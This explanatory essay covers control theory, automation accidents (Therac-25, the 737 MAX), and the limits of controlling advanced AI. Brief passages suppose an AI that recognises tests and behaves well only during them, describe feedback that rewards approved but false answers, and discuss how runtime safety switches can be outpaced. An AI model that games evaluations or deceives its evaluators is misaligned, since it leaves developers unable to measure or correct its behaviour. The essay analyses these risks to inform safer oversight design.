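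The test for observability is similar. Suppose an instrument measures only position, and two readings a second apart are 4 and 7. The cart was moving at a speed of 3, so the observer now knows its position and, after allowing for the last push, its speed. In matrix form, the instrument is C = [1, 0], and CA, which describes the next reading, is [1, 1]. These two rows are independent, so two readings are enough.

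If the instrument measures only speed, C and CA are both [0, 1], so every later reading repeats the first, apart from the known effect of the pushes. Carts at positions 4 and 4,000 give the same readings forever, and the observer can't distinguish them with any amount of data or computing power. The observer can keep track of the position only if told where the cart started.

Now suppose that two identical carts respond to the same radio signal. Every push changes both speeds equally, so if the carts start at rest 5 metres apart, they will stay 5 metres apart whatever the operator does. The operator can predict the distance between them but cannot control it.

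Kalman proved that any linear system (one whose rule only multiplies and adds, like the cart's) divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect a part (controllable) and whether the outputs reveal it (observable). A record of inputs and outputs identifies only the part that is both. One of his examples is a circuit containing a coil and a capacitor whose effects cancel out. If the circuit starts with no stored energy, its current is always proportional to the voltage, so an engineer who tested it from its terminals would take it for an ordinary resistor, even though the voltage is changing the charge and the magnetic field inside. Kalman noted that his theorem and Moore's results on finite machines express the same abstract facts.

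### Replacing a long forecast with many short ones

For example, a machine might follow the rule x → 2x + u, where x is its distance from a target and u is the control input. Without control (u = 0), x doubles at every step. An instrument measures x with an error of up to 0.001.

If the operator measured x once and worked out all the pushes in advance, the initial error would double at each step, and after ten steps the machine could be more than 1 away from its target. The operator could instead measure x at every step and apply a push of −2 times the reading. This leaves a deviation of twice the instrument's error, which is at most 0.002. The deviation stays within that limit even after a million steps, because each new reading replaces the old error instead of adding to it. Both methods use the same machine and instrument, but the first needs a forecast ten steps ahead and the second only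 one step ahead.

The second method also works despite small disturbances and small errors in the operator's rule. If gusts of wind add as much as 0.01 to the deviation at each step, the deviation stays within 0.012. If the rule is slightly wrong and deviations actually grow by a factor of 2.1, the correction leaves a tenth of the deviation, and the next correction removes most of that.

However, badly chosen feedback does harm. With a push of −4 times the reading, a deviation of x becomes −2x, then 4x, so the machine swings from side to side, twice as far each time. Walkers on the Millennium Footbridge gave this kind of feedback when they adjusted their steps to its sway.

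### Steadying a chaotic machine

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), doubles small errors on average with each step, so nobody can forecast it for long. Yet a controller can hold it steady with tiny adjustments.

The map has a resting point at 0.75, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75 again. The resting point is unstable. The slope there is 4 − 8 × 0.75 = −2, so a small deviation d becomes −2d at the next step. Suppose that the controller can change the multiplier slightly, from 4 to 4 + δ. This adds δ × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875δ, to the next value, so

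next deviation ≈ −2d + 0.1875δ

The right-hand side is zero if δ = 2d / 0.1875, or about 10.7 times the deviation. Starting from 0.76, the controller first raises the multiplier to 4.107:

| Step | Value with the multiplier fixed at 4 | Value with control | Multiplier the controller uses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7600 | 0.7600 | 4.1067 |
| 1 | 0.7296 | 0.7491 | 3.9899 |
| 2 | 0.7891 | 0.7500 | 3.9999 |
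| 3 | 0.6656 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 4 | 0.8903 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 5 | 0.3907 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |

If the controller may change the multiplier by no more than 0.1, it can act only when x is within about 0.009 of the target. From a typical starting value, x enters that range after roughly 150 steps on average. Nobody can predict the exact step long in advance, but the controller only has to measure x and wait. Once control begins, measurements with an error of 0.001 are enough to keep x within about 0.002 of the target indefinitely. An error of the same size in the starting value makes a forecast of the uncontrolled map useless by the tenth step.

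In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating cycles, so it never follows one for long. The experimenter picks the most useful cycle, waits until the system comes close to it, and keeps the system there with small nudges. The experimenter doesn't need the system's equations and can estimate from past measurements where the cycle lies, how fast deviations from it grow, and how much a nudge shifts the cycle.

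They tested the method in a computer simulation of the Hénon map, a chaotic rule with two variables. For each limit on the size of the nudge, they started from 128 random points and measured the average wait before the system came under control. The wait grew as they lowered the limit, roughly as their theory predicted. When they added random noise, it occasionally knocked the system off its cycle, and the system then wandered chaotically until it came close enough to be controlled again. If noise did this often, the method would be useless.

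Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can even be an advantage. If a machine follows a stable cycle, small nudges produce only small changes. A chaotic machine can follow many different cycles, and its operator can switch between them without rebuilding the machine.

The first laboratory test, cited in the Physics Today review *controlling chaos*, came the same year. William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano applied the method to a thin magnetic ribbon whose stiffness depends on the surrounding magnetic field. They had no equations for its motion. With small changes to the field, they made the ribbon's motion repeat every cycle or every second cycle, and switched between the two at will.

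Once the controller has taken over, anyone can forecast what the ribbon or the map will do. In these cases the control makes the machine predictable, so nobody has to be able to predict the machine before controlling it. But small nudges can only stabilise a cycle that the system already contains. Holding the logistic map at 0.6, for example, would take a much larger change, because the controller would have to lower the multiplier from 4 to 2.5.

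### How much information control requires

Suppose a machine doubles its deviations at each step, and its controller receives readings over a slow link. The readings so far place x within a range 0.01 wide. By the next step, the range has doubled to 0.02. A one-bit message can identify which half contains x, which brings the width back to 0.01, so one bit per step only stops the uncertainty from growing. If each message can take three values, about 1.58 bits, it can identify which third contains x. The range then shrinks by a third at each step, and after ten steps it is less than 2 per cent of its original width.

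The *data-rate theorem* generalises this. To bring a linear system to rest at its target, the controller must on average receive more than

Σ log₂ |λ|

bits per step, where the sum covers every growth factor λ whose size is greater than 1. A system with growth factors 4, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The direction in which deviations halve adds nothing, because the machine corrects those deviations by itself. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004), in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, proved that the same formula holds near a resting point of a smooth nonlinear system, provided that its inputs can stabilise it at all. At 0.75 the logistic map has a growth factor of 2, so its controller needs more than one bit per step. Cleverer software can't get round this limit.

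Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if every message must come from the same fixed set, the number of different messages needed is the growth factor *a*, rounded down to a whole number, plus one. A growth factor of 2 therefore requires three messages. For any factor from 1 up to but not including 2, two messages are enough, which is one bit per step.

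The simplest scheme uses the bit to indicate which side of the target x is on. Suppose the growth factor is 1.5, random disturbances move x by at most 1 per step, and x starts within 4 of the target. If x is positive, the machine will carry it to somewhere between 0 and 6. A push of −3 leaves it between −3 and 3. After the disturbance, x is still within 4 of the target, so the scheme can continue forever.

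An unusually large disturbance would break this scheme, so Kostina and colleagues occasionally use a bit to tell the controller whether x is still in the range it expects. If x isn't, the controller stops pushing and checks wider and wider ranges until it finds x again. They proved that the typical deviation stays bounded even though a single disturbance can be arbitrarily large, as long as very large ones are rare enough.

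How much information the controller needs also depends on what people want from the machine. Nair and colleagues give the example of the tent map, which generates one bit of new information per step when left uncontrolled. A forecaster would need all of that information to follow the map's course. But a controller that only has to keep the value between 0 and 1 needs no information, because the map never leaves that range on its own.

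### Must a controller be as complicated as the machine?

W. Ross Ashby, who built the box with two switches and two lamps, had already tied control to counting. His *law of requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances. Suppose that 12 different faults can strike a machine, that its operator has three possible responses, and that different faults always lead to different results if the response is the same. However well the operator chooses, at least 12 / 3 = 4 different results remain possible. In general,

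number of results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Ashby summed this up by saying that only variety can destroy variety. This principle sounds like a proof that a simple controller can never manage a complicated machine, and people sometimes use it as one.

But the law applies only if different faults lead to different results. A roof keeps out light rain, heavy rain and hail with a single response, and pulling the plug stops a washing machine at any point in any program. In both cases many different disturbances end in the same result, so the division doesn't apply. The law is a real obstacle to steering a machine precisely through many kinds of trouble, but a much smaller one to stopping it, assuming that stopping is safe and the plug is within reach.

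In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant made a stronger claim in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." They meant, roughly, that a good regulator behaves like a simplified version of the thing it regulates. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator might as well begin by building a model. If they were right, people could hardly expect to control a machine they didn't understand.

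The proof doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and that later attempts to extend it have often needed strong assumptions. Researchers have also built many simple robots that do their jobs without any apparent internal model.

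Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what "model" means. They count a regulator as good if there is a set of acceptable combined states of the regulator and its surroundings that the pair never leaves once inside. Suppose that a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 22, and that the room warms or cools by one degree per step. The heating is then on only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and off only when it is between 20 and 22, so an observer can treat "on" and "off" as beliefs that the room is in the corresponding range. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always find beliefs like these for a good regulator, that the beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive, and that they always imply that the goal is being met.

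The belief may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door without having any changing state, so under the theorem it can be interpreted as having one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues say this interpretation is possible but not necessarily worth taking seriously. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers, since a theorem that applies to doorstops can't show that anyone must build a model first.

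Controlling a system requires some knowledge of it, but that knowledge can be limited to how the system behaves near one state. The controller that steadies the logistic map uses three numbers: the resting point, the slope of the map there, and the effect of a small adjustment. It needs no information about the rest of the map.

### Machines that settle down by themselves

Sometimes a machine becomes predictable without a controller, because its output serves as its next input. Von Foerster illustrated this with the square-root key on a calculator. Starting from 81, repeated presses give 9, 3, 1.73, 1.32 and 1.15, approaching 1. Zero stays at zero, but every positive number, however small, leads to 1.

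Someone who watched only the display could soon predict the result without knowing what the key does. They couldn't work out the rule from the result, because a key that took fourth or tenth roots would also end at 1. Von Foerster thought these stable results were the only thing people can rely on in an opaque machine.

They are less reliable than he suggested. The logistic map also feeds its output back as its input, but it doesn't settle. Even when a machine settles, an observer who has learned only the final pattern doesn't know what will happen when the surroundings change. The observer also hasn't chosen the pattern, and a machine can settle just as firmly into one that nobody wants, as the overloaded server did when its customers' programs kept resending their requests.

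### When information is missing or late

In his 1960 article, Wiener described human action as feedback too, and used this to explain how people could lose control of machines that have no will. He compared an operator without information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. Being able to act is useless without knowing when to act. FirstEnergy's operators were in this position before the 2003 blackout, after their alarm program had stalled.

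Wiener's other concern was speed. A driver with working brakes may see a wall and still hit it before reacting. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises production. By the time the owner learns he should have stopped it six months earlier, he has gone bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell.

A small change to the doubling machine shows how a delay can make a loss of control permanent. Suppose the rule is still x → 2x + u, but no push can be stronger than 1. If x is 0.9, a push of −1 brings it to 0.8, and further pushes bring it to 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0. If x is 1.1, the same push leaves it at 1.2, and repeating it leads to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. The machine passes Kalman's test, which assumes pushes of any size, but once x exceeds 1, the allowed pushes are too weak to bring it back. An operator who notices a deviation of 0.6 at once can correct it, but if the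 operator reacts one step late, the deviation has grown to 1.2 and can no longer be corrected.

A delay also makes long forecasts necessary again. If a correction takes five steps to arrive, the controller has to base it on a prediction of where the machine will be five steps later. By then, the error in the controller's measurement will have doubled five times.

The usual solution is to have another machine react, as the experimenters did with the magnetic ribbon. The people in charge then have to decide beforehand what it should treat as a deviation. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it. He feared that if the rules for victory in war games didn't match what the country wanted, a machine trained on them would win on points while sacrificing national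 survival.

### Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will not be able to predict or control an AI much more intelligent than they are. He makes the argument about prediction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and the one about control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The argument about prediction is a proof by contradiction. If a person could always predict what a superintelligence would decide, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is more intelligent. Yampolskiy accepts that people might still foresee the outcome, just as someone playing a much stronger chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

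For control, he distinguishes four possibilities and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

1. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
2. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
3. Under aligned control, it works out why the passenger wants to stop, perhaps to find a toilet, and drives to a suitable place.
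4. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger wherever it judges best.

In cars further down the list, the passenger's safety depends less on giving good orders, and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy adds that complete explicit control is logically impossible, because no machine can obey the order "Disobey!" Obeying it would mean disobeying it, and vice versa. He supports his case with impossibility results from several other fields, and points out that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence.

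The proof about prediction holds in a limited form. Nobody can predict every move of a better player, or they would play equally well, but they may still predict some moves. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal, and a safety engineer may care about only a few decisions out of millions. Someone with a copy of the program and a faster computer could also learn its decisions by running it, though they would then be relying on the copy's intelligence instead of their own.

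A proof that people can't predict a machine doesn't show that they can't control it. A controller can hold the logistic map at 0.75, for example, without being able to forecast its uncontrolled course. Yampolskiy therefore needs a separate argument that people can't control machines, and the one based on the order to disobey is weak. It shows only that no machine can carry out every order a person might give. A passenger would still have effective control of a car that ignored the order to disobey but stopped whenever asked.

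The trade-off between the four kinds of control is a more serious difficulty. Wiener raised it in discussing slavery: a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A machine that only follows orders is as dangerous as the worst order it receives, while one that corrects bad orders must sometimes overrule people. A machine therefore can't be completely obedient and also free to correct every bad order, but some mixture might be safe enough, as it is with a human pilot who normally follows instructions from the ground but may refuse one that would cause a crash.

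Yampolskiy is also right that nobody has shown how to control an AI far more capable than people. This isn't evidence that control is impossible, but the successes of control theory don't show that it's possible either, because they rest on assumptions that such an AI might not meet.

### Where control theory stops applying

A controller can steer only what its measurements reveal. A thermostat next to a fireplace will keep that corner at 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets cold. Moving the thermostat fixes this, because people know what temperature is and how to measure it elsewhere. Developers who want a language model to give honest answers may be able to measure only whether people approve of the answers. Feedback will then push the model towards answers that people approve of, including false ones that people can't check. Kalman's test doesn't help here, because nobody has expressed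 honesty as a variable in an equation.

The tests also require the engineer to know roughly what each input does to the state. For the cart, that knowledge is in B, where a push changes only the speed. Nobody has such a description of how further training changes a neural network. When Betley's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the training also affected the model's answers about enslaving humans. In control theory terms, the input changed parts of the state that nobody had planned to change and that the usual measurements didn't cover.

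In a conflict, the assumption that fails most badly is that the machine doesn't adapt to its controller. A cart responds the same way to a push no matter who gives it or why. A tenant who wants more heat than the landlord allows can hold a bag of ice against the thermostat. The sensor and switch still work as designed, but the tenant now controls the heating. Kostina and colleagues' one-bit scheme has a similar weakness, because it recovers from large disturbances thanks to their rarity, and an opponent could cause one every time.

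Engineers can try to include the opponent in the system they are controlling. The system's state then includes whatever the opponent has learned about the controller, which the opponent has an incentive to hide. An AI system that could recognise tests, and behaved well only during them, would pose this problem for its developers. Even if all their measurements were accurate, they would show only how the system behaves when it detects a test.

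## Operators, hidden modes and protective limits

In many machines, a program makes the routine corrections and a person takes over when the program can't correct a problem. Both need feedback about the machine's state, and the person usually gets it from a screen, gauge or lights. If these are wrong, a well-trained operator with working controls may do the wrong thing, or do nothing because nothing appears to be wrong.

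### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that better automation can make this problem worse. The paper is mainly about industrial plants. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. This left the operator with the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

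Taking over manual control requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched a screen for years may have become a beginner again. They take over when something is already wrong, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. They also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

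Monitoring is no easier, because experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice that theirs had failed before the 2003 blackout. Bainbridge added that if a computer has the job because it decides better and faster than a person, no person can check its decisions in real time.

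Good automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank has a growing leak, and a controller keeps opening the inlet valve further to hold the level steady. The level drops only after the valve is fully open. An operator who watched the valve would have had plenty of warning. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to report such unusual movements and to fail obviously.

Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on reasoning, supported by small studies of operators, and it doesn't show that automation makes machines more dangerous overall. Airliners became much safer as cockpit automation spread. The paper's argument applies to the failures that remain. Operators rarely face these failures, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

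### Pilots surprised by their own aircraft

A *mode* is a part of a machine's state that changes what its controls do or what it does by itself. For example, an autopilot may hold a chosen rate of climb in one mode, and hold the airspeed while letting the rate of climb vary in another. By the late 1980s, many airliners had a flight management system with a long list of such modes.

For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Of the problems they described, 28 were mode changes that no pilot had commanded. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, for example, the system may switch by itself to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb suddenly changes. The switch is a safety feature, but a pilot who misses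 it will misjudge what the aircraft will do next.

In another case, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots didn't enter the new altitude in the computer, and the aircraft didn't begin its descent at the planned point. By the time they worked out why, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its programmed path.

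The questionnaire can't show how common such surprises were, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied and those with a story to tell may have been keener to do so. Sarter and Woods therefore also put 20 pilots in a simulator for an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown this kind of cockpit for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations went much worse:

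- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back.
- Asked how to leave the automatic approach mode, as they might have to do to avoid another aircraft, seven knew no way, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not work.
- When the radio beam that guides the descent failed, its indicators disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at. Some took several minutes to notice.

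The researchers chose these events to expose problems, and some of the results come from what pilots said they would do. A few pilots argued afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. But the experienced pilots clearly outperformed the trainees on only three tasks, which fits Bainbridge's argument that routine work gives little practice for rare events.

### Eight seconds at a keyboard

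The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target, using a beam about a hundred times stronger than the one for direct electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The machine was dangerous if it fired the strong beam without the target in place.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed how this happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986:

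1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient's prescription was for electrons, and filled in the rest of the form.
2. The program took the form as complete and began setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, she noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. The part of the program that positioned the turntable used the new entry. The part that set the beam did not, because it checked for changes only at the start of the eight seconds.
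5. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready", and she switched the beam on.

The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and classed the problem as a minor pause. Its display showed that the patient had received 6 of 202 units. Such stops were frequent and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient trying to get up from the table.

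He had been due to receive 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose). Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months after the overdose. The chambers that measured the dose had probably saturated, which would explain why the display showed an underdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. On 11 April the same operator corrected the same typing error, and the overdose killed a second patient within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her to reproduce the message, and they found that it depended on typing speed. Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to trigger it. A tester who typed slowly would therefore have missed a fault that experienced operators could trigger in routine work.

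The fault was a race condition. AECL had used related software in an earlier model, the Therac-20, which blew fuses and tripped breakers at the University of Chicago up to three times a week whenever new students began using it. A physicist there traced this to the same bug. Nobody was hurt because the Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL left many such protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors and, as Leveson and Turner report, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^−11 without justification.

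Comparing the two machines gives unusually clear evidence that hardware protection works. But the protection also made a deadly bug look like a nuisance, and nobody properly investigated the fuses until people had died elsewhere.

### One sensor and a hidden timer

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down if it rose too steeply. It did this by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS relied on only one. Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* reports that neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS.

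*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes a Lion Air 737 MAX flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 with a newly replaced angle-of-attack vane. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the speed readings disagreed. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. The stabiliser then moved by itself several times. The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault that pilots train for, and turned off its electric motor with two switches. When he turned the motor back on a few minutes later, the movement returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the roughly 96-minute flight.

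He kept control of the aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed, because the switches stopped the movement whatever its cause. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in how people work as a liability, when common safety measures depend on it. This crew's improvising is a good example. But the captain did not mention the switches or the shaking column in his report to the engineers.

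The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. Once the flaps were fully retracted, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and each time the captain pressed a switch on his control column to trim it back up. He countered 21 activations in just over five minutes while the first officer looked for and read out a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Then he handed control to the first officer. The table shows some of the activations. The neutral trim setting is about 4 units, and lower settings point the nose down.

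| Time (UTC) | Pilot flying | Automatic trim, nose down | Pilot's trim, nose up | Trim recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | captain | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.3 |
| 23:28:44 | captain | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.7 |
| 23:30:18 | captain | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 5.5 |
| 23:31:00 | first officer | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | first officer | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | first officer | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
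| 23:31:43 | first officer | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

The two switches were within reach throughout the flight. The first officer took over a minute before the recording ended at 23:31:54. In that minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds, and he trimmed it up for 10. He pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force and told the captain that the aircraft was flying down.

AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and quotes the Indonesian finding that such assumptions "turned out to be incorrect". The captain responded quickly and repeatedly, but he addressed the symptom rather than the cause. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says the Indonesian report blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training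 and poor maintenance.

A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) shows that just after take-off the left vane read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never read more than 15.3. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, which reset a hidden timer in MCAS, and about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS started again.

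This crew knew about the switches and used them, so a third activation did not move the stabiliser. But with the motor off, they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and the force of the air at that speed made the wheel extremely hard to turn. Shortly before the end, the electric trim was working again. At 05:43:21 MCAS trimmed the nose down for another five seconds, and the nose fell from slightly above level to almost eight degrees below it in three and a half seconds. The recording stopped 23 seconds later, less than four minutes after MCAS first activated.

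AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports the Ethiopian finding that repeated MCAS commands, based on the false reading, were the probable cause. The NTSB (2022), the US air accident investigator, published its comments separately because the Ethiopian report had left them out. In further comments, it said that a bird had most likely broken the vane, and that Boeing had given operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. Both points matter for deciding who was responsible, but they don't explain why one broken vane could repeatedly push down the nose of an airliner. The crew's difficulties also suggest that a written warning was not enough.

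### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson turned such cases into a general theory in 2004, and set it out in full in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas investigators traditionally look for a chain of failures that starts with a broken part or a mistake. People and programs at every level, from the autopilot to the airline and the regulator, are supposed to keep a system within safe limits. Each needs a goal, some means of acting, feedback and a *process model*, which represents the state of whatever is being controlled and how it responds.

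A controller with a wrong model of the process it controls can fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. In the Lion Air crash, MCAS was using a false angle-of-attack reading, the pilots didn't know about MCAS, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would diagnose the problem in seconds. At Tyler, the turntable was set for electrons while the beam was set for X-rays, and the operator could judge the machine's state only from the screen.

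This approach covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Turner noted that coding errors like the Therac-25's are unusual, and that most accidents involving computers come from flawed requirements, such as ones that omit a situation nobody thought of. MCAS, for example, did what its designers had specified. The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any accident afterwards, since someone always turns out to have misunderstood some part of the system. Investigators and designers can use it to find good questions, but not to estimate probabilities.

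A process model can also be accurate without being detailed. The Denpasar captain only needed to know that the stabiliser was moving by itself and which switches would stop it. Good safeguards therefore reduce how much people need to know to keep a machine safe.

### Interlocks and mode displays

An *interlock* prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, switches off when someone opens the door. The interlock needs only one measurement closely related to the harm, whatever caused the danger.

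A protective limit also has to act before the harm is done. The Therac-25 had a shut-off that needed three high readings in a row and took 0.3 seconds, by which time the patient had received the overdose. After the Tyler accidents, AECL planned a separate circuit that would stop the beam after a single strong pulse. In January 1987, before AECL had installed the planned changes, a different software fault caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner cite an AECL manager who said the planned hardware and software changes would have prevented this overdose, although the company had drawn them up before anyone knew of that fault.

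Bainbridge concluded that people can't be the safeguard against a failure that develops within seconds. The designers need a reliable automatic response, and if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

Interlocks fail when they measure something slightly different from what matters. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a gusty wind. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software allowed it only when the aircraft's weight had compressed both main landing legs. One leg touched down about nine seconds after the other, so the crew couldn't brake properly, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. Interlocks also disappear over time. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that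 engineers still fit.

A display of the current mode helps only if it shows the machine's actual state, which the valve light at Three Mile Island did not. Operators must also notice the display in time, which is hard when the sign of trouble is that something has disappeared. Even a correct display may not prevent an accident. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco with its automatic throttle in a mode that would not maintain speed. The cockpit display showed this mode, but the pilots expected the throttle to keep the aircraft fast enough. The aircraft hit a sea wall, and three passengers died.

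### Limits on force and speed

Designers can also restrict what a program can do, so that its mistakes stay small enough to correct. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing announced that MCAS would turn on only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would always leave pilots able to overcome its trim with the control column.

The original program also limited each activation to about 2.5 units. That is small if MCAS acts once, but nothing limited the total over repeated activations. A useful limit has to cover everything a program can do before someone intervenes. Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the program has to switch itself off, which is acceptable only because the aircraft can fly without it. The comparison also misses the fault if ice freezes both vanes at the same angle.

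Stock exchanges slow the market with *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices fall far enough, so that people can find out what is happening. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops all trading for 15 minutes. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. For individual shares, the exchanges set a band around the average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either side for a large company. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

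A very short pause can be enough to stop a market crash. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the exchange that traded the futures contracts halted trading in them for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. The halt didn't require anyone to predict how the trading programs would interact. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one case doesn't prove it.

Traders adapt to circuit breakers, however. China introduced one in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market after 7 per cent. On 7 January it closed the market within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. Many analysts thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. In the United States, nearly 1,300 separate halts on 24 August 2015 made prices less reliable because traders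 could not value funds whose shares had stopped trading.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed an arrangement called *Simplex* in the 1990s. The machine normally runs on a complex controller that may perform well but that nobody can fully check. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. A small switching program, also proved safe, monitors the machine and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. Sha compared this with the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a plainer backup based on the older 747's.

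In the doubling machine with weak pushes, x → 2x + u, no push u can be stronger than 1, so the simple controller can recover only while x is below 1. Suppose a neural network chooses the pushes. If the switch can inspect each one before it takes effect, it can calculate 2x + u and refuse any push that would take x beyond 0.9, however the network chose it.

If the switch can measure only x, the network could move the machine from 0 to 1 with one bad push, and the simple controller could never bring it back. If the network's pushes are limited to 0.2, the switch can safely wait until x reaches 0.35 to take over, because the worst push from just below that point moves the machine to 0.9, where the simple controller can still recover. In general, the switch can safely intervene later when the complex controller is allowed to do less in one step.

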